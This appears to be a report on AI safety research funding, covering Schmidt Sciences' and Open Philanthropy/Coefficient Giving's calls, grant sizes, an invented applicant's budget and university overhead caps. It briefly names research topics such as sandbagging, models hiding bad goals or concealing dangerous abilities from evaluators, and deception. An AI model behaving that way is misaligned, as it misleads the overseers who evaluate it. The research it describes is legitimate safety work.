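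Owain Evans, who wrote the 2021 call's section on truthful AI, Yarin Gal, and Sergey Levine are in Schmidt Sciences' directory of recipients for the safety program but not in Granted AI's list for SAFE-AI. They probably received awards from the 2025 call, but the directory does not divide recipients by call. Most of these projects should finish between late 2026 and early 2027 if they started on time, so it is early to judge them by their papers.

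### The 2026 call

Schmidt Sciences offered two tiers of funding in its Science of Trustworthy AI call, which closed on 17 May 2026. Tier 1 grants are worth up to $1 million, and Tier 2 grants are worth $1 million to $5 million or more. Both last one to three years, and a team could apply to either tier or both, according to Schmidt Sciences.

The call has three aims. The first is to explain and predict misalignment, in which models that have gone through all of a company's safety training still learn goals that lead them astray in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or over long interactions. The second is to develop better measurements and interventions, including ways to control what a model learns and not just what it says. The third covers both the oversight of systems whose work people cannot check directly and the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. The oversight work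 includes the problem Ajeya Cotra described in the 2021 call, where people rate actions they do not understand.

Schmidt Sciences demanded more of tests than it had in 2024. It warned that benchmark proposals would be uncompetitive without a credible argument that the benchmarks were valid. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and predictive validity if its results predict how a system will behave in use. A deception benchmark, for example, might mostly measure how well a model follows an instruction to play a liar. Schmidt Sciences also warned against vague promises to "explore" a subject, and wanted applicants to say what they would learn if the project failed.

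Schmidt Sciences preferred proposals from several investigators and laboratories working together. For Tier 2, it gave priority to projects that were clearly a main focus of the lead investigator. This makes sense for grants of this size, because a well-known professor can sign a proposal and then leave the project to a postdoc.

Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in summer 2026 but had not listed any awards by mid-September. It may have told the winners privately. The University of Washington laboratory announced Caliskan's 2025 award only in April 2026, so a delay of some months in announcing a grant would not be unusual. Until Schmidt Sciences lists the awards, there is no way to know how many Tier 2 projects it funded, or whether any university received close to $5 million.

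Researchers with smaller projects had other options that year. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability research on detecting and steering deceptive behavior in language models, according to TDAI. It also helped fund a call on interacting AI systems, with grants of up to $1 million for one to two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. It was also among the backers of the British-led Alignment Project. When it joined in July 2025, the coalition planned to spend up to $20 million, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025).

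### Why the grants grew

| | 2025 call | 2026 call, Tier 1 | 2026 call, Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest award | $500,000 | $1 million | $5 million or more |
| Length | 12 to 18 months | 1 to 3 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Largest award per year, at full length | $333,000 | $333,000 | $1.7 million or more |

A full Tier 1 grant over three years pays the same amount per year as a full 2025 grant over 18 months. It gives a laboratory more time, as the longer AI2050 fellowships do, but not more staff. The main change is in Tier 2. At the Texas prices, a large Tier 2 grant could support ten students, with money left over for engineers and computing.

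Schmidt Sciences wants larger projects because, in its view, many demonstrations of unsafe behavior are isolated, and fixes that work on one model often fail on another. Ambitious projects need a lot of computing, several kinds of expertise and time. It wants sustained support for research that could change the field rather than incremental work.

Schmidt Sciences also explained that it made the 2025 grants shorter because reasoning models were new and poorly understood, and it wanted teams that could deliver substantial results quickly. A three-year project that began by asking how the first reasoning models behave might well have been out of date before it ended. The later move to a longer term therefore does not mean that the earlier grants failed.

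Still, the new terms suggest some dissatisfaction with the earlier calls, which divided their money among at least 47 projects. Most of these grants were probably too small to pay for more than a few people. Small grants let many laboratories try something, but they are poorly suited to finding out whether a result holds across many models, which takes repeated experiments and a lot of computing. The warning about benchmarks may also reflect what Schmidt Sciences learned from SAFE-AI, a call specifically for testing methods.

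Other explanations are plausible. A new program often starts with small grants because its staff do not yet know the field, and by 2026 Schmidt Sciences' staff knew many of its researchers. Schmidt Sciences may have had more money to spend. Or it may have been responding to competition, since Open Philanthropy had offered $40 million in 2025. A professor with several funding options is less likely to reorganize a laboratory for $300,000.

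### Do universities lack the resources?

When Schmidt Sciences announced the SAFE-AI awards in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), it claimed that university researchers "lack access to the resources required to contribute effectively". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a lot of useful work needs only a good idea and modest computing. Kolter was at a university when he helped show that the safeguards on three of the best-known chatbots could fail, which was among the more influential safety findings of 2023.

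The claim is much more convincing for research that requires training large models or running very many experiments. Renting even four GPUs, the number typical of academics in the 2024 survey, would cost $87,600 a year at $2.50 an hour each. That is nearly all of Kumar's award, so for a grant that small, free computing could be worth as much as the money.

Schmidt Sciences gave SAFE-AI recipients access to OpenAI's models and to computing from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit Hendrycks co-founded. In 2025 it again offered the center's computing, along with credits for OpenAI's reasoning models. It has not published how much of either a typical project received, so the value of this support is hard to judge.

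Credits suit researchers like Kang, who need to run agents on many tasks and record how they perform. They are much less useful for interpretability, because customers cannot see a commercial model's internal computations. They were not ideal for studying chains of thought either, since in 2025 OpenAI generally showed customers only a summary of its reasoning models' chains of thought. Researchers in these areas need models they can download and chips to run them on, so the shared computing was probably the more valuable part of the offer.

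Neither form of support lets academics study how a company trains its largest models, although the 2026 call's first aim is to explain why that training goes wrong. University researchers can train smaller models and look for the same failures, as Jacob Steinhardt recommended in 2021, but they cannot be sure that the largest models fail for the same reasons. More chips would reduce this problem but not remove it, because companies also keep their data and methods secret.

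The program's dependence on OpenAI for credits was another weakness, because the company could change its prices or withdraw a model halfway through a study. OpenAI also had personal ties to the program. Kolter sat on its board while receiving one of the grants, and the program's advisory board included a member of OpenAI's technical staff and someone from Open Philanthropy, according to Granted AI. None of this is evidence of interference, and it would be hard to advise on such research without knowing people at the companies. But a program meant to strengthen independent science is better off with several suppliers.

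The 2026 terms offer better computing support. Applicants can request money for computing and spend it where they like, or ask to use Schmidt Sciences' own computing resources if there is room. The credits now come from more than one model developer. Recipients can also get help from professional software engineers through the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, another Schmidt Sciences program. This help may matter as much as the computing resources, since a doctoral student who is good at research may have little experience running software on hundreds of GPUs.

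## Open Philanthropy's $40 million call of 2025

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and about half of it went to benchmarks for AI agents. Alexander Berger (2025), its chief executive, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that this spending was "too slow" and that the organization was now trying to catch up. Its main attempt was an open call for technical safety research, which began in February 2025.

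### Why spending had been slow

Berger's two main reasons were that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior staff and that its earlier technical grants had produced disappointing results. He did not identify those grants, but the 2021 call was a large part of the spending, so he may have had some of the professors' projects in mind. He also thought the staff had been slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. By 2024 researchers could look for signs of self-preservation in real systems, whereas earlier they had mostly had to argue about future ones.

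Ajeya Cotra managed the technical grants until 2024, when she decided to focus on tracking AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy looked outside for a senior replacement with extensive safety experience, failed to hire one, and gave the job to Peter Favaloro late that year. In an online discussion before the call opened, a critic guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for technical safety. Favaloro did not give a number, but he agreed that a staff shortage had held back grants for a year or two. He had hired some junior grantmakers and was planning an open call. He also said that when the staff looked for good projects they were missing, they found surprisingly few ready to fund.

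Hiring more grantmakers would fix a shortage of staff, but they would have little to do if the real shortage was of projects. Open Philanthropy described the call as "partly an experiment" to learn how much demand there was for safety funding. Berger was considering whether to advise Good Ventures to spend much faster on risks from AI, and the answer mattered because that decision depended partly on whether his staff could find good uses for the money.

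### What the call offered

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Projects had to study large language models or produce findings that could plausibly apply to them. The staff listed 21 research areas in five groups:

- Adversarial machine learning (five areas): trying to make models break their safety rules, and building better defenses.
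- Sophisticated misbehavior (five areas): finding out when models might deceive people or hide what they can do.
- Model transparency (seven areas): using a model's internal workings to understand, monitor or change its behavior.
- Trust from first principles (two areas): developing theories that predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.
- Alternative approaches (two areas): thinking more clearly about the risks, and finding entirely new ways to align systems far more capable than people.

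The staff marked eight areas as favorites, four of them in adversarial machine learning. They set a high bar for three others, including both areas in the last group, and encouraged anyone who could choose their subject to avoid those three.

The staff discouraged proposals for entirely new approaches, even though they wrote that many current safety techniques would probably fail on AI systems much smarter than people and that better ones would require fundamental research. One practical reason is that such proposals are very hard to judge. The staff acknowledged that the list leaned toward subjects they already knew and was not meant to rank what was most important.

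A professor's chance of getting a grant therefore depended partly on who worked at Open Philanthropy. Jake Mendel, who joined the team in late 2024, knew interpretability and theory well. A fellow grantmaker, commenting on Mendel (2025), *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, thought that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in both subjects. Another reader complained that most of the grantmakers did not understand the hard parts of alignment well enough to fund work on them. That reader had been pressing the team to fund different research, but the colleague's comment makes the complaint more credible.

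### From 300 words to a payment

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy read these as they arrived and aimed to reply within two weeks. It then asked promising applicants for their research plans, timeline, budget and organizational structure. For a small grant, this information and a short video call would usually be enough. For a larger one, the staff wanted to further discuss their main concerns about the project. Successful applicants had to pass legal checks before Open Philanthropy would pay them.

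At first the staff hoped to decide within about two months of the application. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a later version of the call, instead set a target of about two months after receiving the full proposal, which it recommended sending within six weeks of the invitation. An application could therefore take about four months even if everyone kept to the schedule, which was still faster than the National Science Foundation's usual review.

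Expressions of interest were due on 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy kept the form open until 15 July for applicants it had told to revise and resubmit. Other people could apply late, but faced a higher bar and slower replies. Staff had also planned to stop taking full proposals on 15 July, but dropped that deadline to spread out the work. They said they would consider proposals into August and September while gradually becoming more selective.

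Staff also tried to change what people asked for. Mendel said that in about late 2024, before the call, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing, and he encouraged Gross to plan something more ambitious. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal eventually received $1 million and founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. Mendel told the story to recruit more grantmakers, so he had reason to choose a striking success, and a professor with teaching duties can't expand a plan a hundredfold so easily. Still, it suggests that applicants could use their 300 words to start a conversation with staff before settling every detail.

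### Five kinds of grant

| Kind of grant | What it paid for | Suitable for a professor? |
|---|---|---|
| Research expenses | Access to AI models, cloud computing, data from paid participants | Yes, and for graduate students |
| Single project | Salaries and research expenses, usually for six months to two years | Yes |
| Academic start-up package | Setting up a new professor's laboratory | Yes, for new professors and people seeking a post |
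| Existing research organization | General support for a body outside academia | No |
| New research organization | A new body outside academia, or a new team at an existing one | Only for a professor willing to build something outside the university |

An established professor would normally have chosen between a grant for research expenses and a project grant. The first suited someone who already had students but could not afford the experiments they wanted to run. Coefficient Giving's example is a graduate student who needs more computing for an ambitious project. Open Philanthropy expected to decide some applications for research expenses faster. A project grant could also pay for people.

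The start-up packages were the most unusual part of the offer, since universities normally provide this money themselves. New professors often win their first outside grants in subjects where they already have results, so a laboratory's work in its first two years can influence what it studies for the next ten. A funder that wants more safety laboratories might achieve more by helping a new one start than by persuading an established professor to change direction. Funding a new professor is also riskier, because they have no record of running a laboratory.

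The university may also reduce its own package when a foundation offers one, which would save the department money without giving the professor much more to spend. Open Philanthropy did not say how it would prevent this. A candidate could reduce this risk by getting the university's offer in writing first.

Open Philanthropy did not require applicants to have a job offer, so people still looking for a faculty post could apply, even if they were also considering industry. A start-up package could have influenced some of their decisions by reducing industry's advantage in access to computing, though it could do little about the difference in salary.

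### An invented applicant

Helen Duarte is an invented applicant. In early March 2025 she is a postdoc who studies how language models work internally, and a public university has offered her a professorship starting in August. The university's costs are the same as those in the Texas budget, and Open Philanthropy will pay overhead of up to 10 percent of direct costs.

She first has to choose a research area. Her work would fit the area on finding how models represent ideas, which is neither favored nor discouraged. But the staff especially want research that puts this kind of knowledge to practical use, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave, so she should describe her work that way if she honestly can.

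If she asks only for research expenses, $60,000 would rent eight GPUs for about four months at $2.50 an hour each. She could get useful results before she arrives, but the money would not pay anyone's salary.

A project grant for two doctoral students over two years would cost about $296,000. But she will arrive too late to recruit students for fall 2025, so her first students will probably start in fall 2026. If the grant begins when she does, half of it will be over before they arrive. She could hire a postdoc in the meantime, or ask for the grant to start later.

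A start-up package fits her situation better. Supporting two students for five years would cost about $740,000, or about $806,000 with the same computing, which is well within the call's range. The money would also not be tied to one project, which matters because her best idea may change after a year of running a laboratory. Open Philanthropy did not publish a maximum length for start-up packages, so she would have to ask whether five years was acceptable.

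Applicants could send several expressions of interest, so she might send one for the start-up package and another for computing she could use sooner. If she submits both on 10 March and everything takes as long as planned, she should hear back by 24 March, send full proposals by 5 May and receive decisions in early July. She would probably have to accept or decline the professorship before then. She could not count on Open Philanthropy's money when she decided, but she would know how much funding she had before moving.

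### Changes since the 2021 call

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $16.6 million in the latest published total | Roughly $40 million planned |
| Subjects | Four research directions | 21 research areas |
| Size of grants | Usually up to $1 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million |
| First application | Description of two to five pages, with a CV and budget | 300 words |

The wider range of grant sizes helped people seeking either small or large grants. A $50,000 grant would not cover a doctoral student for a full year at the Texas prices, but it could pay for experiments. Few professors could have used $5 million well unless they were building a center.

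Some of the 2025 research areas developed from earlier ones. In 2021, Rohin Shah had raised the problem that a system might hide a bad goal. Open Philanthropy asked researchers to study this directly, for example by testing whether models could conceal dangerous abilities from their evaluators. Truthfulness and honesty, the largest group among the 2021 recipients, had no area of its own in 2025, but a professor in that field could still apply by focusing on deception.

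Applicants also had less to explain than in 2021, when they had to describe how their research could reduce the risks. In 2025 Open Philanthropy encouraged applications even from researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics, and said only that it might later ask them to connect their proposals to its concerns. This made it easier for newcomers to apply, but also for researchers to relabel existing work as safety research, though staff could check for this in the full proposal and at least one conversation.

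Universities were less central to the new call than they had been in 2021, when nearly all recipients worked at one. In 2025 Open Philanthropy designed one kind of grant, the start-up package, especially for academics, and two for organizations outside universities. The packages were a real improvement for new professors, but Open Philanthropy did not set aside any of the $40 million for them or for universities generally.

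### What came of it

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have published the number of applications, the total awarded through the call or a full list of recipients. The closest available figures are for the whole technical safety program, whose giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The average grant was therefore under $785,000. Berger wrote that the call contributed to the increase, but some of the money went to organizations the staff already knew, so the call alone accounted for less than $157 million. It probably reached the planned $40 million, though nobody outside the organization can confirm this.

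The 2024 figures also vary. Berger first put the 2024 figure at roughly $50 million, and Mendel put it at $40 million. They may have counted different grants, or one may have counted money committed and the other money paid. Giving at least tripled by any of the three figures.

A few grants are public. Huan Sun, the Ohio State computer scientist who shared a $500,000 SAFE-AI award, won two grants through the 2025 call, according to her college's 2 September 2025 announcement, which Granted AI reprints. Schmidt Sciences had announced the SAFE-AI awards seven months earlier, so the two organizations were again funding some of the same laboratories.

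Rui Zhang of Penn State is probably a recipient. In the *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, Klemin (2025) listed a university interview with Zhang among media coverage of Coefficient Giving's work. Zhang studies how to reduce sandbagging, in which a model tries to appear less capable than it is. This topic matches one of the 21 areas almost exactly, but Klemin did not mention the call or the size of any grant.

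The call also funded nonprofits. One of them, Redwood Research, received $1.1 million to work with outside researchers on related projects, according to Good Ventures. Some of those researchers may have been academics, in which case universities benefited without being the legal recipients.

Good Ventures identifies the call in its description of the Redwood grant. If it does the same for the call's other grants, adding them up could give a partial total. The count could still miss grants, since Berger warned in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's database, which was almost identical to Good Ventures', generally left out money from other donors.

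### Demand for money and a shortage of grantmakers

Favaloro had found few projects ready to fund before the call, yet a year later his team had tripled its giving. Mendel thought the impact of a typical dollar had stayed about the same. If he was right, Open Philanthropy had not run out of good projects to fund in 2024. But he was judging his own team's grants while recruiting for the team, and most of the projects could not have finished yet.

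The team had also tripled in size, but by late 2025 it still had only three grant investigators. If those three had handled all of the year's grants, each would have had nearly 70, or more than one a week. Open Philanthropy had changed how it approved grants from the call so that the team could work faster. Berger wrote in early 2026 that other teams were considering a similar change.

Some outsiders doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. When a Coefficient Giving grantmaker argued this in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one commenter named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, has temporary staff who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. The grantmaker replied that an organization may be able to use more money without using it well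 enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and that some were waiting for a review nobody had time to do. The reply is reasonable, but its second part supports much of the commenter's argument. If a good organization is waiting only because nobody has reviewed it, a quicker and less thorough review now might do more good than a thorough one next year.

Open calls only find projects that people think to propose. The same grantmaker wrote that important gaps remained because Coefficient Giving had not received good applications to fill them. Its staff were therefore spending more time deciding which projects should exist and recruiting people to start them. This takes much more work per dollar granted than reviewing applications, and they had closed one open call to make time for it. This was probably the AI governance call, since the grantmaker worked in that field. *Request for Proposals: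 AI Governance* lists a deadline of 25 January 2026.

### What Coefficient Giving opened in 2026

In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI grants might not grow dramatically that year, because helping new organizations get started could delay the spending. But by September the organization expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and building the field, compared with $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August.

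Much of this went out in very large grants. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, four times the planned budget of the 2025 call, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research was to receive more than $70 million over two years. Among the published examples, the closest to an academic project was an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation. By then, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

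Coefficient Giving's new calls in 2026 did not directly replace the 2025 call. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), one offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how advances in AI could affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, with applications open until 21 August. Professors could apply for research funding, but the call was not about technical safety, and Coefficient Giving did not want proposals for new AI health tools.

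In September Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and particularly hoped to attract people working at the leading AI companies. A professor prepared to start an institute might be a good candidate, but Helen Duarte, who wants to hire two doctoral students, would not fit the call well.

As of September 2026, Coefficient Giving does not appear to have opened another broad call for technical safety research, but it may still do so. MATS, a program that trains safety researchers, offered a 2026 fellowship with Coefficient Giving's technical safety team in which fellows might review the literature, consult outside experts and write a section of a future call.

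## Overhead and paperwork between funders and universities

Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences both limit overhead to roughly a tenth of a grant, while large American universities charge the federal government several times that rate. The caps leave more money for research, but the university has to cover the difference, and some universities now ask the professor to find money for part of it.

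### How a university gets its rate

A negotiated rate has a facilities part, which covers building depreciation, utilities, maintenance and libraries, and an administrative part, which covers payroll, purchasing and compliance with research rules. The government has capped the administrative part at 26 percent since the 1990s, according to *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, a brief from the NEA, a large American teachers' union. Each university negotiates its own facilities part after a federal review of its research costs. Harvard negotiates with the Department of Health and Human Services and has separate agreements for its medical school, its school of public health and the rest of the university.

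Harvard University's *FAS and SEAS Policy on Assessments and Indirect Costs* (2025) lists a rate of 68.5 percent for on-campus research in its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and its engineering school. Duke's rate was 61 percent in 2025, according to NEA. Harvard charges 26 percent for off-campus research, which equals the administrative cap, presumably because those projects use few of its buildings. If so, at least 42.5 percentage points of the on-campus rate pay for facilities.

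The overhead rate is an average for the whole university, so chemists and computer scientists pay the same percentage. A group that studies language models on rented GPUs needs offices and someone to run the payroll, but no fume hoods or hazardous waste disposal, so its actual overhead is probably lower than the rate. A group that keeps its own GPUs on campus may have higher overhead, because the GPUs use a lot of electricity and need cooling.

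As in the Texas budget, a university applies its rate only to part of the direct costs, a base called modified total direct costs. Even if every direct cost were in the base, overhead at Duke's rate would be about 38 percent of the total. Harvard University's *Policy for the Application of Indirect Costs to Sponsored Awards* (2013) includes salaries, supplies, services and travel in the base. It excludes tuition, student stipends, major equipment and the part of each subaward (money passed to a partner institution) above $25,000.

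Because of these exclusions, overhead can depend on whether a university buys or rents computing power. Harvard would add no overhead to a federal grant for $100,000 of GPU servers, but renting the same computing power from a cloud company would presumably count as a service and add $68,500.

### The funders' caps

Universities may charge Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, overhead of up to 10 percent of total direct costs. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* also bars the lead university from charging overhead on money it passes to partners. Open Philanthropy's earlier version has the same limit but does not mention partners.

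The rule on partners prevents two universities from taking overhead on the same dollar. If a professor with a $500,000 grant sends $200,000 to a colleague at another university, the professor's university can charge at most $27,273 in overhead on the remaining $300,000. The partner can charge $18,182 if it keeps to the same 10 percent limit. Together they get $45,455, the same amount one university would get if it did all the work.

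Schmidt Sciences pays no overhead unless the award agreement expressly allows it. If the agreement does, overhead may not exceed 10 percent of the total award, staff must approve the rate in advance, and the budget must list overhead on a separate line. For its safety program, Schmidt Sciences allows up to 10 percent across the entire project, according to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions*.

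Schmidt Sciences limits overhead to 10 percent of the total grant, which allows slightly more overhead than Coefficient Giving's limit of 10 percent of direct costs. In Coefficient Giving's example, a $110 grant can include $10 of overhead, but a $100 grant cannot, because $10 is about 11 percent of the remaining $90. A professor who reuses a Schmidt Sciences budget with the maximum overhead therefore has to change it for Coefficient Giving.

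### A $500,000 award

The table applies each rule to a $500,000 award at a university with a 55 percent overhead rate, somewhat below Duke's. It assumes that every direct cost is in the base. The shortfall is how much less overhead the university receives than it would charge at 55 percent on the same direct costs.

| Rule | Direct costs | Overhead | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy: 10% of direct costs | $454,545 | $45,455 | $204,545 |
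| Schmidt Sciences: 10% of the total | $450,000 | $50,000 | $197,500 |
| Schmidt Sciences: no overhead agreed | $500,000 | $0 | $275,000 |
| University's full 55% rate | $322,581 | $177,419 | $0 |

Open Philanthropy's cap leaves the professor $131,964 more for research than the full rate would. At the Texas prices, that covers the direct costs of one student for almost two years.

The actual shortfall is usually smaller because few projects consist entirely of costs in the base. If $100,000 of the direct costs is tuition and equipment, the university would not have charged its 55 percent on that amount, so the shortfall drops by $55,000, to $149,545 under Open Philanthropy's cap and $142,500 under Schmidt Sciences' 10 percent.

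Open Philanthropy's 10 percent overhead cap also applies to tuition and equipment, on which universities collect no overhead from federal grants. A university would collect more overhead under the cap than under federal rules from a grant that paid only for a server. At a federal rate of 55 percent, the cap yields more whenever less than about 18 percent of direct costs are in the base on which federal overhead is charged. Most grants for students and postdocs have a much larger share in the base.

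### How universities respond

Many universities keep lists of the overhead rate each foundation pays. The University of Washington's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2025) has about 140 entries. Nearly half of the foundations listed pay no overhead, and none pays more than 30 percent. The Simons Foundation, a major funder of mathematics and basic science, pays 20 percent, and the Gates Foundation pays 15 percent. A 10 percent cap is therefore ordinary for a foundation and unlikely to surprise a university.

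The lists are less useful for these funders. Neither Washington's list nor Carnegie Mellon University's *Foundation Indirect Cost Policies* (2023) includes Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Futures, from which Schmidt Sciences grew, pays no overhead according to Washington and up to 10 percent of the total according to Carnegie Mellon. Both could be right, since Schmidt Sciences pays none by default and up to 10 percent by agreement. Both universities warn that a foundation's decision can vary by grant, so the professor should check with the funder before submitting a budget.

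Since November 2025, Harvard University has required its arts and sciences faculty and its engineering school to recover at least 15 percent in overhead on foundation grants, excluding major equipment. Harvard calls the policy a pilot. If the funder pays less, someone else has to cover the difference. On the $500,000 award, with no equipment, the gap is $22,727 under Open Philanthropy's cap and $17,500 under Schmidt Sciences' 10 percent. If Schmidt Sciences agreed to no overhead, the gap would be $75,000.

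If the funder allows it, the professor can close the gap by charging the grant for costs that Harvard would normally pay, such as rent, office supplies or part of the professor's academic-year salary. These costs then count as direct, so the grant stays within the funder's cap on paper, but it adds less to the laboratory. A professor with unrestricted money can use that instead. Harvard rarely grants waivers, and in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences the dean's office must approve any waiver above $50,000.

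Harvard exempts fellowships and other awards that directly support students, but not faculty-led grants that pay a student's salary or tuition. A professor would therefore have no overhead gap to cover for a student with a Buterin fellowship, but probably would if the same student were paid from the professor's Schmidt Sciences grant.

Harvard also accepts the funder's limit on overhead for early-career awards, provided that the funder reserved the opportunity for early-career researchers and the professor is untenured and within ten years of the doctorate. Open Philanthropy's start-up packages for new professors might well have qualified, although they were part of a call open to everyone. The exception could matter to new professors, who are unlikely to have much unrestricted money.

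The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York is stricter with established researchers. Its standard rate for nonprofit funders is 25 percent, or 8 percent for fellowships and training. The school's *Non-Profit Indirect Cost (IC) Waiver Policy Implementation Guidance* (2025) allows departments to apply to funders that pay less, but the dean must approve any resulting award in writing. The school accepts such awards for junior faculty, students and fellows, and for senior faculty whose other grants already bring in plenty of overhead. It decides other cases individually, so a mid-career professor could spend months winning a grant and then have the school refuse it.

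Mount Sinai's rules show how strict a university can be, though it is a medical school and few of the professors in these safety programs work at one. Mount Sinai and Harvard both introduced their current rules after the federal government had tried to cut overhead payments. Fear of losing federal money may have made them less willing to subsidize foundation grants, but neither gives this as its reason.

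### Does a published cap help researchers?

People who defend published caps on overhead argue that they help professors keep more of their grants. A professor can point to a rule that applies to every university instead of having to persuade an administrator whose job is to collect as much overhead as possible.

University policies support this argument. Harvard University tells its staff to look for the funder's published limit on overhead and, if there is none, to recover as much as they can. The Icahn School of Medicine does not let a professor request a lower rate than the funder allows. If a foundation allows 25 percent and the professor asks for only 10 to make the budget more attractive, the school will insist on 25. A foundation that sets no limit out of generosity may therefore end up paying for less research.

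A cap on overhead does not remove the costs, because the university still has to heat its buildings and process payroll. Harvard says that unpaid overhead takes money from its other priorities. Small colleges have less money to divert, and some states, such as South Dakota, do not allow them to use state funds or tuition to cover unpaid overhead, according to NEA. A low cap may therefore matter little to Harvard's finances but discourage a poorer university from taking a grant at all, which would hinder a funder trying to spread safety research to new places.

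A grant's cost to the university depends partly on the period considered. One more student in a half-empty office adds very little to this year's building costs, and certainly not 55 percent of the student's other costs. But a university that filled its buildings with projects paying 10 percent overhead would eventually struggle to maintain them or build new ones. Safety grants are such a small part of computer science funding that most universities can probably absorb the shortfall for now. The caps would be harder to defend if foundations paid for most academic research.

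The cap also works as an informal matching requirement. When a university accepts $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, it may be adding well over $100,000 in services from its own funds. Universities do this voluntarily and for good reasons, such as keeping a researcher whom a competitor would like to hire. As a result, a funder's list of grants understates what the research costs.

### The dispute over a federal cap

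In February 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would pay universities no more than 15 percent for overhead. NIH expected the cap to save $4 billion, which it said it would spend on the direct costs of research, according to Higher Ed Dive's *NIH cap on indirect research costs struck down on appeal*. Over the next four months, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Defense announced similar limits. Of these limits, NSF's mattered most to computer scientists.

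Universities and their associations sued all four agencies and won. A federal judge struck down NSF's cap on 20 June 2025, seven weeks after NSF announced it, according to *Higher Education Associations Fight Federal Cuts to Indirect Cost Rates* (2026) by the American Council on Education, one of the plaintiffs. In January 2026, an appeals court unanimously ruled that NIH had violated both a spending law and its own regulations. *Trump administration abandons Supreme Court challenge to NIH indirect cost cap* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported in April that the administration had let the deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case pass.

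If the caps had survived, Open Philanthropy's overhead terms would have been much closer to NSF's. On $454,545 of direct costs, a university would have received $68,182 in overhead at the 15 percent federal rate, only $22,727 more than from Open Philanthropy. Universities would also have lost a great deal of money and might have been less willing to subsidize foundation grants.

The administration still wants lower rates. The president's 2027 budget proposal includes the 15 percent NIH cap, according to CAP (2026), an association of pathologists, but that change would now have to go through Congress. On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for federal grants. When two applications were otherwise equal, agencies would prefer the institution with the lower overhead rate, according to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules*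 (2026). Harvard, whose rate is 68.5 percent, would be at a disadvantage in such cases.

The proposal would also require researchers to get agency approval before charging conference travel to a federal grant. Foundation money would then become more useful, even to a professor with enough federal funding, because a foundation can let students travel without that approval.

Congress has barred the White House from finalizing the new rules through 11 December, under a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The ban also covers any substantially similar rule (The Legal 500, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026). University groups were still warning Congress about the proposal in early November (Knott, *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026). At that point universities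 could still charge federal agencies their negotiated rates, but nobody knew what would happen after the ban ended.

### Gifts that look like grants

If a university takes no overhead from gifts, Coefficient Giving may be willing to send the money through the university's gift office to meet Coefficient Giving's 10 percent limit on overhead. The professor has to request this in the proposal, and Coefficient Giving's staff then work out the details with the university. This does not work at Harvard, which charges at least 15 percent on a laboratory's spending from a gift, except for direct student support, and normally refuses gifts whose donors forbid the charge.

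Schmidt Sciences also prefers gifts. Its grants require a contract with terms on intellectual property, governing law and who pays if something goes wrong, which university lawyers can spend a long time negotiating. If a gift would create more work for a particular university, Schmidt Sciences is willing to discuss a grant.

Yet Schmidt Sciences also expects annual reports on the research and the spending, and it uses them in deciding whether to continue paying. Under tests like Carnegie Mellon's, the financial reports alone could make this a sponsored grant. A professor may therefore plan on a gift with no overhead and learn after the award that the university considers it a sponsored grant. A professor would be sensible to show the university the funder's terms before submitting a budget.

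OpenAI posted a standard agreement for its superalignment grants, but said that its money for universities would generally be a gift and that it would negotiate different terms. It aimed to finish its checks and send the money within a month of preliminary approval, which was a fast target, especially if a university wanted to change the agreement.

### Yearly payments and longer jobs

Schmidt Sciences pays for multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants. It expects to continue funding if the research goes well but does not guarantee later payments. A team with a three-year, $1 million award might have received only about a third of the money when it starts hiring.

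This arrangement lets Schmidt Sciences stop paying for a failing project. It also shifts a good deal of risk to the professor, who may have promised a student several years of support or persuaded a postdoc to move abroad. If the next payment does not arrive, the professor has to find the salary elsewhere. A professor with several grants can usually do this, but a new one may have to offer one-year contracts, which are less attractive to good candidates.

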